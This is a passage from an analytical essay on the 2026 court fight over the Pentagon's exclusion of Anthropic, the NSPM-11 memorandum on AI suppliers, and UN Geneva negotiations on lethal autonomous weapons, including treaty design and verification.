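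Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of the company's public statements. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this reading of the statute could reach ordinary commercial features, such as a supplier's ability to send software updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now punish any contractor for lawful restrictions it dislikes.

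The two rulings can coexist because the statutes are worded differently, but in practice the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic stands. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

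### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon holds that an elected government should decide which lawful operations its forces carry out. Voters can remove a president but not a company's directors. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they use it. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to commanders' uncertainty about this.

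Anthropic holds that Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that a supplier may decline to sell it for those purposes. The company that trains a model may well know more about its failures than the buyer. A supplier's refusal does not stop the government from buying another model or building its own.

These positions conflict less than one would expect from the lawsuits. Thayer accepts that a company may turn down the government's business, and Anthropic does not claim a right to a military contract. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought software elsewhere. Extending the ban to other contractors was much harder to justify, because it penalised Anthropic for a refusal that Thayer considers legitimate.

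The government has a better claim than its suppliers to decide what its forces may do. But "all lawful uses" rules out only what the law prohibits, and Congress has not banned fully autonomous weapons. The main limits on them are in a directive that the department was about to rewrite. Deference to the elected government would be easier to defend if Congress had voted on the question.

### Why a contract is a weak substitute for law

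A company's contract terms limit only the use of its own models. Suppose that five companies could supply a suitable model and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing to let the military use it in autonomous weapons. The chance that all five would refuse is only about 33 per cent (0.8<sup>5</sup>), so the Pentagon would probably find a willing supplier. In reality, each company would know that a competitor might take the contract and that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing.

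The people at risk have no say in the limits a supplier writes into its contract. The wording may be secret, the company can drop the limits in return for money, and a civilian injured by the weapon usually cannot enforce them. Even the supplier may struggle to enforce them, because it may not see what officers do with its software on a classified network. Without a settled definition of autonomous weapons, the two sides could also sign a prohibition and disagree about which drones it covers.

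The Anthropic dispute also weakens Forethought's hope that suppliers' contracts could help prevent a coup. Trump and Hegseth could remove the company that insisted on the contract, so they did not need to change it.

A supplier's refusal can still be useful while there is no law, though it works better as a warning to legislators than as a lasting limit on an army. It forces officials to state openly what they want to be free to do, and in this case it contributed to the unease in the Senate that led to several bills.

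### What NSPM-11 says about suppliers

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses the measure, which many consider a response to the Anthropic dispute.

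Part of this is sound, since no army should depend on software that a company could switch off during a battle. The ban on unapproved changes would also help weapons reviewers, because a supplier could no longer retrain an approved system without telling them.

It is less clear whether "prevent use" covers a model that its maker has trained to refuse certain tasks. If it does, agencies would have to reject restrictions like those Anthropic built into Claude, as well as some of the law-following AI agents that O'Keefe and colleagues propose. The memorandum also requires AI to operate within the law and bars unlawful surveillance, but it relies on commanders and agency heads to enforce those limits. An agency that still needs an offending supplier can grant it a waiver for up to a year. The agency must report the waiver to two of the president's advisers, but the memorandum does not require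 it to tell Congress.

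## International negotiations on autonomous weapons

NSPM-11 applies only to American agencies, and an army that limits its own weapons has no assurance that its rivals will do the same. A treaty could provide some assurance. Governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014, and on 21 November 2026 they agreed to keep working on a text until 2028.

### How one state can stop a text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members. The convention is a framework, and its protocols set the limits on particular kinds of weapon. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. The protocol on blinding lasers had 111 members in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese account of the November conference.

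Members decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. This rule is sensible because countries with advanced weapons take part knowing that nobody can outvote them, and they are more likely to follow rules they have accepted. But the rule gives an objecting state more power than it needs to protect itself. A state that dislikes a protocol could decline to join it, but by objecting it stops all the others from adopting one under the convention. It may still choose to object because a popular treaty can change what allies and voters expect even of states outside it.

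### Twelve years of talks

The first meetings were informal. In 2016 members created a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 members asked it to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be legally binding.

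The group spent 30 days over three years in formal meetings on this task. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft in 2024 so that delegations would argue about wording instead of repeating their positions. Support for moving to negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025)). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 members of the convention, which is a majority of its membership.

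The final session ran into the early hours of 5 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought changes, some of them fundamental, "at last minute", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria did not name the delegations. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes, but does not attribute particular deletions to either.

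The chair had also held many informal consultations. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement before the text was public (The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*), so outsiders had little chance to object to the last deletions before governments accepted them.

### What the experts agreed and what they cut

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. It excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the specific target and the timing. Most of the Ukrainian drones that steer themselves over the last stretch would fall outside this description because an operator has marked the target. The Zaporizhzhia drone would fall within it if the software really chose the propane tanks. Target lists like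 Lavender's would fall outside it, no matter how quickly an officer approved each name.

Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers at a January consultation feared the word "identify" would narrow the description. A sentry gun that fires at any movement, for example, arguably selects a target without identifying it. The chair had added a clause to deal with this, but those observers thought it inadequate.

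On human control, the report calls for a responsible chain of command, suitable limits on target types and on the scale, duration and area of an operation, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. It also calls for measures against biased data and automation bias, and says that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". This allows a commander to exercise them before launch, as the Pentagon's directive also does.

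According to Human Rights Watch, the final version dropped references to ethics, to the weapons' design and development, and to their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing traceability could be especially harmful, because it concerns whether anyone can reconstruct what a weapon did. Specialists who examined the Zaporizhzhia wreckage had to infer what the weapon had done.

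The report retains a weaker predictability requirement. In den Bosch said it requires people to be able to understand the weapons' use and expected effects in different circumstances. But Brazil's delegate objected that the report does not recognise a prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Without that prohibition, an army that knows its drone behaves erratically in fog has less clear guidance on whether it may still use the drone.

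### Bans on some weapons and limits on the rest

Many governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaigners want a two-tier treaty. In the ICRC's version, the first tier would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people directly. The second would allow other autonomous weapons but restrict how armies use them, for instance by limiting the area and duration of an attack.

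A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would belong in the second tier, whereas a drone that uses facial recognition to find and attack people would be illegal. Weapons aimed at vehicles are harder to classify, because an army could program a drone to recognise a type of car instead of its driver and still kill the driver. A ban on targeting people therefore needs strict second-tier limits on attacking vehicles in places where most vehicles are civilian.

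Delegates disagreed about whether the September report had kept the two-tier approach. France and Spain said it had, while Cuba said it had not. Both views are understandable, since the report contains restrictions, but only on systems that cannot comply with existing law. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained that the experts had only confirmed general principles and had not agreed on the content of new bans.

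### Whether existing law is enough

In a paper dated 4 November, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It thought autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used them properly. It preferred a non-binding document, which states could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as the technology changed.

Russia also maintains that the existing law of war fully applies to weapons that use AI, and it sees no convincing case for preventive restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it should take. India did not ask for a ban either, but it supported more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology.

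Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules are not specific enough. The law already requires an army to distinguish civilians from combatants, but it does not specify how often a program may fail to do so before using it becomes illegal. Austria fears governments will answer such questions differently. New Zealand thinks a treaty would set common standards and outlast voluntary ones.

In September, the American delegate unintentionally supported part of this argument by saying that the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons. If specialists still disagree after more than a decade, the rules give commanders limited guidance. That does not prove the guidance must be binding, and the American argument for flexibility is sound for technical details. But a treaty can put those details in an annex that members can amend more easily, as the Chemical Weapons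 Convention does.

Singapore objected that a binding treaty would have little effect if the states most capable of building the weapons stayed out. When a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on negotiations in October, the United States, Russia and Israel voted against, and China abstained.

### The November conference

The review conference, which members hold every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on the 21st. Members could not agree on its agenda or rules of procedure, so they never formally reviewed how the convention was working. On autonomous weapons, they settled on a compromise between rival proposals.

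| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Another proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision | An instrument whose legal status is open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

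Under the decision, the experts are to write, by consensus, an instrument that explains how the law of war applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. They must also consider whether the law needs developing and recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The decision does not contain the word "negotiate", but it is some progress, since the previous task was only to collect elements for such a text. A single state can still block the report in 2028, including any recommendation for a protocol.

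Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. She acknowledged that António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted an agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate" and that Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

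Nakamitsu is right about the wording, but the campaigners have better grounds for their pessimism. The states that oppose binding rules gave up little in November, and the mandate gives them no new reason to change their minds by 2028.

### Checking compliance when autonomy is software

A treaty would also need a way to check whether its members were complying, even though a permitted drone and a forbidden one may differ only in their software.

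Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and has loaded forbidden software on 1 per cent of them. An inspector who examined 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one drone with the software (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). This method would work well for hardware, but the army could delete software before the inspector arrived and reload it after she left.

Records of attacks would be more useful. An agreement could require states to record the software version and the operator's last command for every strike, and to deposit a digital fingerprint of that record with a neutral body the same day. After a suspicious attack, investigators could check the record against the fingerprint to see whether anyone had changed it, but they could not tell whether it was true in the first place. Armies would also worry that an enemy who obtained the records would learn how to deceive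 the software.

Limits on hardware are easier to check than limits on software. A drone with a 30-minute battery cannot search a city for six hours, whatever program it runs. But a cap on flying time would also restrict drones that people steer remotely, and armies that depend on them would resist it.

Software updates are as much a problem for a treaty as for national weapons reviews. Acheson reports that observers wanted the text to require new training and technical support whenever developers modify a system. France and the United States both listed the review of modified weapons among the questions the experts had not settled. Modified weapons may be the most promising subject for the next two years, since two major military powers on different sides of the treaty question both want to discuss them.

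A treaty would have some value even if verification were poor, as with the ban on blinding lasers. A ban gives military lawyers a reason to reject a project and gives an engineer who knows about a violation something definite to report. These protections are weak in a state that punishes dissent, so its rivals would still have reason to suspect violations.

### A treaty outside the convention

The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it. On 29 October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to proceed to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. The United States had supported a milder Assembly resolution on these weapons in December 2024. The October vote could not bind the five opponents or change the convention's rules.

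Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, has suggested starting negotiations in the Assembly if the convention fails, according to A News. A treaty to regulate the arms trade is a precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3 a few days later. China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia never signed it and the United States never ratified it. Governments also negotiated the landmine ban outside the convention.

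Russia says moving the talks elsewhere would be counterproductive. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also supports keeping them where they are, and warned in September that several parallel processes would deepen divisions. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of members can call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 members that already favour negotiations would be enough to call one, but its participants would probably still try to adopt the protocol by consensus.

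A treaty without the main military powers would do little to protect civilians from those powers' weapons, but it could restrain the many states that buy drones abroad and stop companies in member states from supplying banned parts. These benefits are modest but could begin before 2028. Leaving the convention would be easier to justify if the experts make no progress in 2027.

### Whether the talks count as deliberation

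Of the five conditions for adequate deliberation, the Geneva talks best meet the one on hearing different views. Small states speak alongside large ones, and the ICRC and campaigners have submitted papers for years. But Stop Killer Robots complained, according to A News, that governments excluded civil society and observers from many of the discussions in November. The talks also lack the armies' evidence on errors, and the United States has proposed only voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law.

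The power to refuse does not work as intended in the fifth condition, because the conference cannot refuse a weapon. Any member can refuse a new rule, and while members disagree, each government may continue to adopt any weapon it considers lawful. Delay therefore favours the states that want the fewest limits.

Some delay is reasonable on a difficult subject, and the agreed description of the weapons could help national legislatures write laws. But talks that began in 2014 and will report in 2028 cannot meet the condition that deliberation come before commitment, because armies are already using some of these weapons. Governments could have paused the most disputed uses while they talked. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear tests in late 1958, when they began negotiating a ban, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. A pause on autonomous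 weapons would be harder to verify, because no army can yet detect a rival's software update, whereas each nuclear power could detect most of the others' explosions.
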